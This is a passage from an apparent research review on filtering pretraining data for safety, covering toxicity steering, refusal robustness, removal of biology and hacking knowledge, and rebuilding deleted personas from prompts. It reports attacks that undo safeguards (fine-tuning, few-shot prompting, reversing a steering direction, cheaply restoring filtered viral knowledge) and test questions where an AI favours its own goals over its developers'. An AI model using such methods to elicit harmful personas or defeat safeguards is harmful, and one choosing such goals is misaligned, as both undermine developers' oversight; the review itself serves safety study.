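The benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan data. Beyond that, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model. With the two kinds of fine-tuning, toxicity was lowest at 10% or 15%. Larger shares may have helped less because the untreated models kept getting more toxic, so the same treatment had more to undo. Li and colleagues would recommend far less than 25%, and they say developers would have to find the best share by experiment.

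Without steering, an automated search for prompts that make a model carry out harmful requests succeeded on 80% of requests for the clean model and 82% for the model trained with 10% 4chan data. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The search covered 200 requests, so the gap between the steered models is only 15 requests, which could easily be due to chance.

### Why rare features are hard to steer

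Li and colleagues explain these results by how a model stores features such as "this text is toxic". Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has more features than it has dimensions to put them in, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. The researchers define the entanglement of feature i as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

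Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every j other than i

Here vᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the feature's direction. An entanglement of 0 means the feature shares nothing with any other, and 1 means it coincides with another feature or is its exact opposite.

Entanglement matters because steering one feature also moves the features that overlap with it. If h is the model's activity and v is the toxicity direction, steering by an amount α gives

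h′ = h − αv

and the reading along any other direction w changes to

w · h′ = w · h − α(w · v)

With an overlap of 0.8, reducing toxicity by 10 units changes the other feature by 8 units. If that feature is something useful, such as "this text is about a minority group", the model gets worse at an unrelated task.

To test whether rare features are more entangled, the researchers trained a tiny network with four internal dimensions on 12 features. No arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions can keep every overlap below about 0.43. The average feature had an entanglement of about 0.8, and features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than average. The entanglement of these rare features fell toward the average as the researchers added data for them.

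This explanation is plausible for the larger models too, but the evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues report probe accuracy for Olmo-1B, but not how much toxicity overlaps with other features. Medium and strong steering also raised the loss more in the 4chan model than in the clean one, which seems to be the opposite of what we would expect from lower entanglement. However, the same steering setting may move the two models by different amounts, and steering did less damage to the 4chan model relative to the toxicity it removed.

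A well-separated toxicity direction could also help people make a model more toxic. Anyone with access to the model's parameters could reverse the sign of α, and the separation that made the 4chan model easy to clean up might also make it easy to turn abusive. Li and colleagues tested steering only to reduce toxicity, so their results don't show how much abuse someone could bring out by steering the other way.

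### Training on only the safest text

Maini and colleagues found that training their models on only the safest web text made them less safe. They scored the text from 0 (safe for any audience) to 5, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections, and gave all the models the same safety tuning, which included harmful requests paired with refusals.

Right after this tuning, the main models in the study seemed equally safe, with attack success rates near zero. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school math problems. This data is harmless, but such training often weakens a model's refusals. The attack success rates afterward were:

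| Text used in pretraining | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text that had scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text that had scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never shown unsafe text fails to learn how to respond to it. Sam and colleagues later found something similar in base models, but several researchers worked on both studies, so the later study is not an independent replication.

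Rewriting turned the page about the lynching postcard, for example, into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The model therefore learned about the subject without learning from the original text. But rewriting both restored information about harm and added a disapproving tone, so the drop from 43.8% to 33.6% could come from either change. A version with neutral rewrites, such as encyclopedia entries, would help separate their effects.

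### Attacking the filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues tested two of these 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on ordinary data and one on filtered data. Both were instruction-tuned and did about equally well on general tests. The researchers attacked each model in several ways, then gave it 250 harmful requests it hadn't seen before. GPT-4o graded whether the answers complied and whether they would have been useful.

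The fine-tuning attack trained the models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers for about 1,200 steps, and the filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average than the ordinary one. The few-shot attack put such examples in the prompt instead, and the filtered model was much more vulnerable to it than the ordinary one. Two other attacks, one using optimized prompts and one disturbing the model's internal activity, had little success against either model.

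The retest and the ablation by Maini and colleagues used different fine-tuning data, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the ablation, the model trained on the safest text did worse after fine-tuning on harmless math, which tests how well refusals survive unrelated training. The retest used harmful examples that directly taught both models to comply, which probably made any difference between them smaller.

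It is unclear why the few-shot attack worked so well on the filtered model. Perhaps a model trained on little harmful text continues the examples as it would any other pattern, and only its brief safety tuning discourages it from doing so. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this. They also warn that the models are small and that large ones may behave differently.

Circuit breaking, a defense applied after pretraining, did better than filtering. It trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal activity, and it protected both models well. Filtering also did worse here than in the same team's biology models, which resisted far more fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues take this as support for their suspicion that filtering works against hazardous knowledge but not against propensities.

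### Removing and adding text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* examined a different propensity, a model's tendency to make misaligned choices when it writes as an AI system. In one test question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions of this kind, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. It based 2,671 on articles and podcasts and the rest on a textbook.

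The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. For one of them, they deleted documents that mentioned language models or AI companies, along with documents that combined words like "robot" with words like "dangerous". The filter was deliberately broad and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a news story about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. It removed nearly everything about AI, whether the AI behaved well or badly.

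Other models were trained on all the data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. The documents showed AI systems in situations like those in the article questions, choosing either the misaligned or the aligned option. None of the documents matched the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option. In the test that produced the figures after post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant), the prompt also described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

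| Training text | Base model, articles | Base model, textbook | After post-training, articles | After post-training, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Misaligned examples added only in the last 9% of training | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
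| Aligned examples added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Text about AI removed, aligned examples added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

Filtering clearly improved default behavior here. Random guessing would give 50%, so the filtered model's 30.9% and 21.7% can't be due only to not understanding the questions. On a personality test, however, its answers were closer to random than the unfiltered model's, and it scored higher on traits such as psychopathy. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that the model had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

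Post-training reduced the advantage of filtering from 14 percentage points to 6 on the article questions and from 18 to 8 on the textbook questions. It improved the unfiltered model on both sets, while the filtered model improved slightly on one and got slightly worse on the other.

The results for models trained with added misaligned examples are harder to explain. When the examples appeared throughout training, the base model did worst of the four main models on the article questions, but after the same post-training it did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that this may have the same cause as the similar 4chan result, with early exposure to bad behavior giving post-training a clearer target. However, a model given such examples only near the end of training remained worse than the unfiltered one.

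I would not rely much on any one of these comparisons. Training each model cost about $35,000, so the researchers trained only one per mixture and couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting on a choice. The most convincing finding is the very large effect of the aligned examples, because it appeared on both sets of questions and in every version the researchers tried.

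After further training on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming exercises, the models made misaligned choices about as often as before. But fine-tuning on subtly bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports made all four main models broadly misaligned, including the filtered model and the one with aligned examples. No kind of pretraining gave consistent protection.

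### Whether a model has to know harm to avoid it

Li and colleagues compare a toxic model to a person who gives offense without realizing it. If a model hasn't learned what people find offensive, telling it to be inoffensive won't help much. Maini and colleagues make much the same argument about harmful requests.

The best evidence for this is the simplest treatment in the 4chan experiment, the instruction to be respectful. On RealToxicityPrompts, it lowered the clean model's score by 0.2 points and the score of the model trained with 10% 4chan data by 21 points, leaving the 4chan model with the lower score. The 4chan model's higher starting score could explain the larger drop, but would not alone explain why it finished below the clean model. Unlike steering, the instruction also doesn't require finding a toxicity direction inside the model.

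4chan posts differ from C4 in more than their toxicity. They are informal and often reply to other people, and training on conversation might make a model more responsive to instructions. The 4chan models also trained on more text. Li and colleagues compared general knowledge test scores after equal amounts of training, and these varied only between 31.2% and 32.8%, but they report no such comparison for toxicity. A model trained with 10% harmless forum conversation would be a useful control.

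Lost variety in the training data is a bigger problem for the study by Maini and colleagues, who acknowledge that training on only the safest text risks losing factual knowledge. A model trained on narrower data might follow its safety tuning less well for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of harm. This objection doesn't apply to the 4chan experiment, where the amount of C4 was constant. It is weaker for *Alignment Pretraining*, where the filtered model's average on general tests was only one point below the unfiltered model's.

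These models have only 1 to 7 billion parameters, and large models train on much more text. If a filter reduced toxic text to 0.05% of a ten-trillion-token dataset, five billion toxic tokens would remain, nearly as many as all the 4chan tokens in the 25% version of Olmo-1B. If the absolute amount matters, a large model would still learn what toxicity is, and filtering would do less harm to later safety training. If the share matters, as in the tiny network with 12 features, filtering would still cause that harm.

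The safety tuning may also favor unfiltered models. All three teams tuned filtered and unfiltered models the same way, and the usual tuning methods assume a model that has already learned a lot about bad behavior. Short refusals may be enough to make such a model draw on what it has learned, while a filtered model might need explanations. The experiments therefore show that filtering combines badly with some standard tuning methods, and a method designed for filtered models might work better.

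The aligned examples in *Alignment Pretraining* often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and decides against it, so they explain the temptation as well as the right choice. With these examples added, the base model did better when the other text about AI was removed than when it was left in. After post-training, the model trained without that text did about as well as the one trained with it, or slightly better. This suggests that a model can learn what to avoid from descriptions, without the original bad examples. But a model can sometimes invert such a description and produce the behavior, so deleting the bad examples doesn't guarantee that the behavior becomes impossible.

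## What removing hazardous knowledge does, and how long it lasts

Hazardous knowledge, such as the chemist's poison recipe in the letters archive, should be easier to remove than toxicity. Filters for it have worked better than filters for toxicity, but researchers have reversed the effect of one with less than $100 of computing.

### Models that score at chance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text about weapons-related biology. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. The unfiltered model answered about half of the questions correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

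A model can do well on this test without knowing any virology, since choosing the longest answer every time scores 46%. The researchers therefore made two harder versions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The second is a fill-in test in which the model assigns a probability to each answer without seeing the others. Its choice is the answer with the highest probability after a correction for length.

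The filtered models scored at about chance on the fill-in test. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models protected by circuit breaking after training. Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text could still have effects that standard tests don't detect.

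The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the weapons-related papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better. A small rise in these scores is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything dangerous.

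### Putting the facts back by fine-tuning

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer has published the parameters. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the papers they had used to build their blocklist, making two passes over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack much better than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

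Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged. We would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge that the model still has, while filtered models have little of that knowledge.

However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs only about $50 if the attacker already has the data. They say it takes roughly 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say their models withstood that much fine-tuning.

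The attack also supplied only 24,453 papers, while the strictest filter had removed about 35 million pretraining documents, most of them harmless. Experts had selected the papers, so they were unusually relevant, but they may not have contained the answers to many of the test questions. We can't tell from this experiment whether the filtered models were hard to teach or the researchers had too little material to teach them with.

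### Putting the facts in the prompt

An attacker can also skip the training and give the model the missing text to read. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract.

The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use facts given in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even when the prompt contained the answer. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, none of the defenses they had tested worked.

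It is unclear how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right abstract can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is strongest when one page contains the answer. A model could add more if the facts were scattered over hundreds of papers and someone had to find them, translate them and put them in order.

A company that keeps its model's parameters private could benefit from the same weakness. It could train the model without the hazardous material, keep that material in a separate database, and let the model consult it only for vetted users.

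### Smaller effects and larger models

Anthropic's filter for weapons-related text had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues report that it lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). They call this a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8, so two-thirds of the margin remained.

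The drop is too large to be noise, but the model started at only 33.7%, so its score had little room to fall. The remaining margin above chance could come from documents the filter missed, from ordinary scientific knowledge, or from tricks such as choosing the longest answer. At the chosen threshold, the filter caused no significant loss on any of the harmless tests. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost points.

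Rathi and Radford studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered to remove medical knowledge. For each filtered model, they estimated how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. At 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual medical tokens was equivalent to cutting training computation by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents.

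The 7,000 figure is less precise than it sounds because it seems to depend on extending a trend line well below the smallest unfiltered model. The study's models spanned about two orders of magnitude in computation, and a factor of 7,000 is almost four. The direction of the trend is better supported, since both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. This happened because unfiltered models improved faster at medicine than filtered ones as they grew.

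The largest models trained without medical tokens scored near chance on two medical exams. Their answers to health questions were often nonsense, such as a claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The models did slightly worse in biology, which is close to medicine, and no worse in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of chosen material. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, while the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering. The two studies used different subjects, models and measures of recovery, so it is hard to say which result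 is more typical.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

The toxicity experiments raised the concern that a model trained on little bad text is harder to make safe. Rathi and Radford tested for a similar problem with medicine. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on both kinds of request using material the models hadn't been trained on.

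The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking, which kept the medical tokens as context, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering worked badly because that model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

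They attribute the good result to the model only having to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A medical term stands out if the model was never trained to predict it, but the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences, so the model has to recognize how they are being used.

This explanation also predicts a limit, which Rathi and Radford found. Their filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects about as well as the unfiltered model could, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all questions on a removed subject, but would struggle to make it refuse one part of the subject and discuss another. Refusing both may be acceptable for a model that lacks the facts in both parts.

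### Why knowledge might differ from propensities

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can robustly safeguard against hazardous knowledge but not against propensities such as toxicity and a willingness to comply with harmful requests. If they are right, the argument that a model has to know harm to avoid it applies only to propensities.

They present this as a hypothesis, and the comparison behind it is loose. The two kinds of experiment used different attacks, and their models differed in size, training data and filters. But there is reason to expect such a difference, because an outsider has to supply more information in one case than in the other.

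Let Y be the set of texts that would serve some purpose, and let q(Y | s) be the probability that the model writes one of them after the prompt s. The information still missing, in bits, is

I = −log₂ q(Y | s)

For blackmail in the unfiltered letters archive, this is about 10 bits, and a sentence that shifts the odds tenfold supplies 3.3 of them. Anyone who wants a blackmail letter can write such sentences, because doing so only requires knowing what a threat sounds like.

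Suppose a procedure depends on 50 independent facts, each with 365 equally plausible values. Each fact takes about 8.5 bits to specify, so the whole procedure takes about 426 bits. Someone who doesn't know the facts can't supply these bits by rephrasing the request.

A prompt can easily hold 426 bits, which would fit on a single page. The open-book test shows that a filtered model can use the facts when someone supplies that page, so filtering protects only when the facts are hard to get.

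The model is missing fewer bits if it can derive some of the facts from others. A standard four-choice test can also understate how much is missing, because choosing an answer takes only two bits, while carrying out a procedure may take hundreds.

### When the missing data are public

Biological sequence models are a good test of this account because most of the data that developers remove from their training sets is in public databases. If an outsider's main problem is finding the information, filtering should be easy to undo in these models, even though what they lack is knowledge and not a propensity.

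Scientists write proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, after removing different sets of viral proteins from the training data. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries.

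In one test, the models ranked mutations by their likely effect, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for a model trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both rose by about 0.23. As with medicine, filtering limited performance specifically on the removed subject and had more effect on larger models.

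Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins from the families they had removed. The table gives the cost of matching an unfiltered model of the same size, at the study's price of $4 per hour for an H100, a processor widely used to train AI. The figures for hidden letters cover unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria.

| Parameters | Predicting hidden letters | Ranking mutations |
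|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1.00–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–24 |

Recovery slightly worsened the models on other proteins, but by far less than it improved them on viral ones.

Recovery takes more computation in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. They found that larger models also needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that the share of training computation fell with size. The results may differ partly because the protein models all trained on the same number of tokens, while the medical experiment gave larger models more data.

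These results fit the information account well. The filter removed real information, and anyone with the public data could restore it with some computing. It also helped that the researchers fine-tuned on the removed families themselves, whereas the biology attack on the text models used only a small collection of papers.

The account also predicts that recovery should be hard without the right data, and the evidence is mixed. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viral proteins, the damage was mostly limited to those families, so the models had not made up for the loss using other families. But permitted data evidently supplied some of what was missing. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The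 same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

Two studies of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, tested how far the recovery of removed knowledge extends beyond the fine-tuning data. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on related viruses while holding some back. When they held back one species, 50 fine-tuning steps on its closest relatives were enough for the model to predict its genome about as well as harmless DNA from the original training data. This took less than an hour on one H100 GPU.

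Recovery was much harder when Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus, the level of classification above species. In one virus family, the model improved by about 20% after 1,000 steps but still did worse than on harmless DNA. In another, it did not improve significantly after 2,000 steps. A filter that removes one species but keeps its relatives therefore offers little protection, because the relatives contain most of the same information.

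Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the same model on 110 public genomes of viruses that infect humans. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4. Before fine-tuning, the median on these genomes was 3.84, barely better than guessing. It fell to 2.16 on the genomes used in the fine-tuning, but only to 3.55 on 12 the researchers had held back. A control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73 on those 12, and the difference from 3.55 was not statistically significant.

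The fine-tuned model also did slightly better than chance at predicting which mutations help an unseen virus evade immunity, scoring 0.59 where guessing would score 0.5. A specialized tool scored 0.8. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no unfiltered version of Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

Wei and colleagues argue that Evo 2 already had some of the relevant knowledge before fine-tuning. Ranking mutations in human viruses by the model's own probabilities gave a correlation of 0.034 with laboratory results. Fine-tuning with 29 hours of H100 time raised this to 0.164, close to the result for a protein model trained without filtering. But a simple probe of the model's internal activity reached 0.159 without any fine-tuning.

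The control weakens what looks like strong evidence of hidden knowledge. The same kind of probe on Llama 3.1, a text model not trained on DNA sequences, reached about 0.10, roughly two-thirds of Evo 2's score. The probe also learned from 5,600 measured mutations, so the researchers supplied some of the information themselves. Wei and colleagues note that even the best correlations are modest and say their findings don't show a real-world threat.

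Undoing a filter takes skill as well as data, but language models may reduce the skill needed. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that they can help people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models, and concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data, which would make filtering harder to undo than it is now, when public databases make the removed data available.

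### Filtering out hacking

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has applied filtering to a much larger model and a different kind of skill. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

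The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still passed 81% of the test. The drop in performance may not be due entirely to filtering imitation data. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material from the text used in mid-training, a phase after general pretraining, and from its reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practices tasks for reward.

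Hacking seems to fall between a propensity and a body of rare facts. Much of it is ordinary programming, which Moonshot deliberately kept. A model that can run code can also find missing information by trial and error, since a failed attempt shows that a guess was wrong. A model that can only write text gets no such feedback on the chemist's recipe.

Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the scores. The company plans to publish the model's parameters by November 4, 2026, which would let outside researchers measure how much fine-tuning it takes to recover the missing 9.5 points.

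## Rebuilding a removed persona from the prompt

Restoring deleted facts takes data and computing, but a prompt alone might restore a deleted persona, because a persona is only a consistent character and a few sentences can describe one. How well this works depends partly on whether the filter left any of the persona behind.

### What a deletion is worth in tokens

As in the letters archive, the prompt serves as evidence about who is writing, and each new token shifts the model's weights over personas.

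Let α be the weight on the blackmailer before the model reads anything, which leaves 1 − α for everyone else. Suppose that, given the tokens before it, the blackmailer would write token t with probability bₜ and the others would write it with probability oₜ. By Bayes' rule, reading that token multiplies the odds of a blackmailer by bₜ/oₜ. After n tokens the odds are

α/(1 − α) × (b₁/o₁) × (b₂/o₂) × … × (bₙ/oₙ)

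If the logarithms of these ratios average β, the odds become

α/(1 − α) · exp(βn)

Here β is the evidence per token, in nats. Setting the odds to 1 gives the prompt length at which the blackmailer is as likely as everyone else combined:

n = (1/β) · log[(1 − α)/α]

With β = 0.5, each token multiplies the odds by about 1.65, and the lengths are:

| Initial weight α | Tokens to even odds | Tokens to odds of 99 to 1 |
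|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 14 | 23 |
| One in a million | 28 | 37 |
| One in a billion | 41 | 51 |

If a filter cuts the blackmailer persona's weight from 1% to one in a million, the persona appears 10,000 times less often on ordinary inputs. But someone who wants to elicit it needs only about 18 more tokens in the prompt, roughly a sentence.

The value of β depends on the text. A word like "the" gives almost no evidence about the writer, and a friendly sentence can be evidence that the writer is not a blackmailer. Filters also tend to miss polite threats, which resemble ordinary letters, so the remaining blackmailers may be harder to distinguish from other writers as well as rarer. If β fell to 0.1, a persona with a weight of one in a million would need about 138 tokens to reach even odds.

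### The theorem behind the arithmetic

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues also gives a prompt length that is enough for an ill-behaved component with weight α to outweigh the well-behaved one. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and prove that some prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. Here γ is a negative ceiling on the ill-behaved component's own average score, and ε is any small margin. Their β counts evidence per sentence, not per token.

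Besides a positive α, the theorem requires that the ill-behaved component stay ill-behaved after every prompt, and that the two components keep differing by more than β nats per sentence on average, however much text the ill-behaved one has generated. If the difference gradually disappeared, further text would no longer help distinguish them.

For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. The first range means that the weight α is between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. At 20 tokens per sentence, the second range is 0.25 to 1 nat per token, so the 0.5 used above is reasonable. In their tests, a chat model's behavior deteriorated after about as many sentences as these estimates implied.

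They also found that β was about five times larger for a chat model than for the base model it came from. They conjecture that the fine-tuning that makes bad behavior rare also makes it more distinct and therefore easier to select. In the token example, cutting α from 1% to one in a million while raising β from 0.5 to 2.5 would shorten the prompt from nine tokens to six. One advantage of filtering is that there is no obvious reason it would raise β.

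### Objections to the fixed mixture

Anyone can write a probability distribution as a mixture, so that step alone tells us little about a real model. Wolf and colleagues could not extract a model's actual components, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. Their estimates of α and β therefore describe the stand-ins, and Wolf and colleagues leave open how well real models decompose.

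The formula also assumes that the hundredth token provides as much evidence as the first, but real text repeats itself. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the evidence from N examples in a prompt as growing in proportion to N^(1−c), where c is between 0 and 1. Suppose the same held for tokens, with c = 0.5 for illustration. Reaching even odds would then take 84 tokens at α = 1% and 763 at one in a million, so the same deletion would add almost 700 tokens instead of 18. Wolf and colleagues' result still holds when evidence weakens in this way, since they also cover components whose differences shrink as a power law, but the prompts get longer.

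A more basic objection is that the model may not be inferring anything about the writer. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) asks whether a model that learns from its prompt is weighing hypotheses about where the text came from or copying patterns from recent tokens. Copying would limit what filtering can prevent, because the model could continue examples in the prompt without a stored persona. It might also explain why such examples worked so well against O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model. If the model does weigh hypotheses, the paper proposes that a more complex hypothesis needs more evidence to overcome its low prior probability. An elaborate persona would then take a longer prompt to rebuild than a simple one.

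### When the weight is zero

If α is zero, the formula implies that no prompt, however long, can bring the persona back. A trained model still assigns a little probability to the kinds of text that were deleted, but this does not necessarily mean it contains a coherent blackmailer persona that the right prompt could elicit.

The formula can only redistribute weight among the personas already on its list. *Selecting* a persona means choosing one from that list, and a short cue is often enough. If a prompt names Sherlock Holmes, the model can supply the violin and Dr. Watson from its training. *Building* a persona means creating one that was not in the training data. For an invented customs inspector, the prompt has to state her history and aims, and the model must fill in the rest with material from other characters.

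Deletion prevents selection but may not prevent building. Suppose a model represents personas as combinations of traits that it treats as independent. A persona with traits 1 to K then gets the weight

α = a₁ × a₂ × … × a_K

where aₖ is the weight of trait k, even if no author in the data had all of them. Five traits with weights of 10% each give one in 100,000, and at 0.5 nats per token the persona reaches even odds after 23 tokens. To make this product zero, a filter has to eliminate one of the traits, which for a blackmailer might mean deleting greed. Real traits aren't independent, and a model could learn from the filtered data that two of them never go together, so the true weight may be much lower than the product.

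The assistant in a chatbot may itself be a built persona. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts the blogger nostalgebraist's argument that developers never fully defined this character. On that view, the model fills the gaps with patterns from pretraining and from the mixed examples of assistant behavior in later training.

### Characters known only from a description

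Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases directly in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote profiles of 109 characters from well-known films and series, and of 102 that language models had just invented. The profiles averaged 622 words for the known characters and 551 for the invented ones, and covered the same fields, such as personality, relationships and goals. Five open models played the characters in interviews and in 18-turn scenes with three characters each, and GPT-4o graded the performances.

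In the interviews, known and invented characters never differed by more than 0.07 points, with scores of roughly 4.4 to 4.7. The scores for the longer scenes, on a different scale, were:

| Model | Known | Invented | Moral | Immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 23.4 | 24.9 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3 | 35.0 | 38.1 | 29.7 |
| Mistral-Small | 31.3 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 22.8 | 24.8 | 26.8 | 20.3 |
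| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.1 | 42.6 | 44.8 | 35.6 |

Every model scored slightly higher with the invented characters, but the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-V3.2. Jun and colleagues suggest that what a model learned about a famous character in training can compete with the profile and the scene. A detailed description therefore seems to work about as well as training on text about the character.

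They caution that this may not hold for short or poor profiles. With a one-line description, a model that already knows the character has much more to draw on than one that doesn't. The invented characters were also new only as combinations of traits. A language model wrote them, so the traits were probably familiar, and nobody had filtered the training data to remove characters of their type. The experiment is good evidence that models can build a persona from traits they know, but it doesn't test what happens when a trait is missing from the training data.

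Every model had more difficulty portraying immoral characters than moral ones, mostly with their goals and morality. The models portrayed traits such as extraversion well. Some of the difficulty came from training after pretraining. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 4.5 points lower with immoral characters than with moral ones before preference training, and 7.6 points lower afterward. Its fidelity to immoral profiles fell from 13.4 to 7.0, while its fidelity to moral ones rose slightly. Changing only how two other models selected words recovered much of the lost fidelity, so those models could evidently play the characters better than they did by default.

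A model's poor performance as a villain is therefore weak evidence that filtering worked. These models had presumably read about plenty of villains, and later training had made them worse at playing such characters.

### Fidelity over a long conversation

It is easier to play a character for 18 turns than for a hundred. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user asked about the character's life and opinions in half of the conversations and for ordinary help, such as a recipe for shortbread, in the other half.

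The models' style, consistency and knowledge of the character all declined over the conversation. The decline was faster when the user wanted help with tasks and smaller in larger models, although every model showed it. Even the longest conversation filled less than three-quarters of the context window, so the models were not simply running out of context.

The models drifted toward the way they wrote without a persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched for word patterns that distinguished a model in character from the same model without a persona. They found 41% fewer of these patterns in the last round than at the start. All eight characters were famous, so a model can drift from a persona even when its training data contain a lot about it. The experiment doesn't show whether invented characters fade faster.

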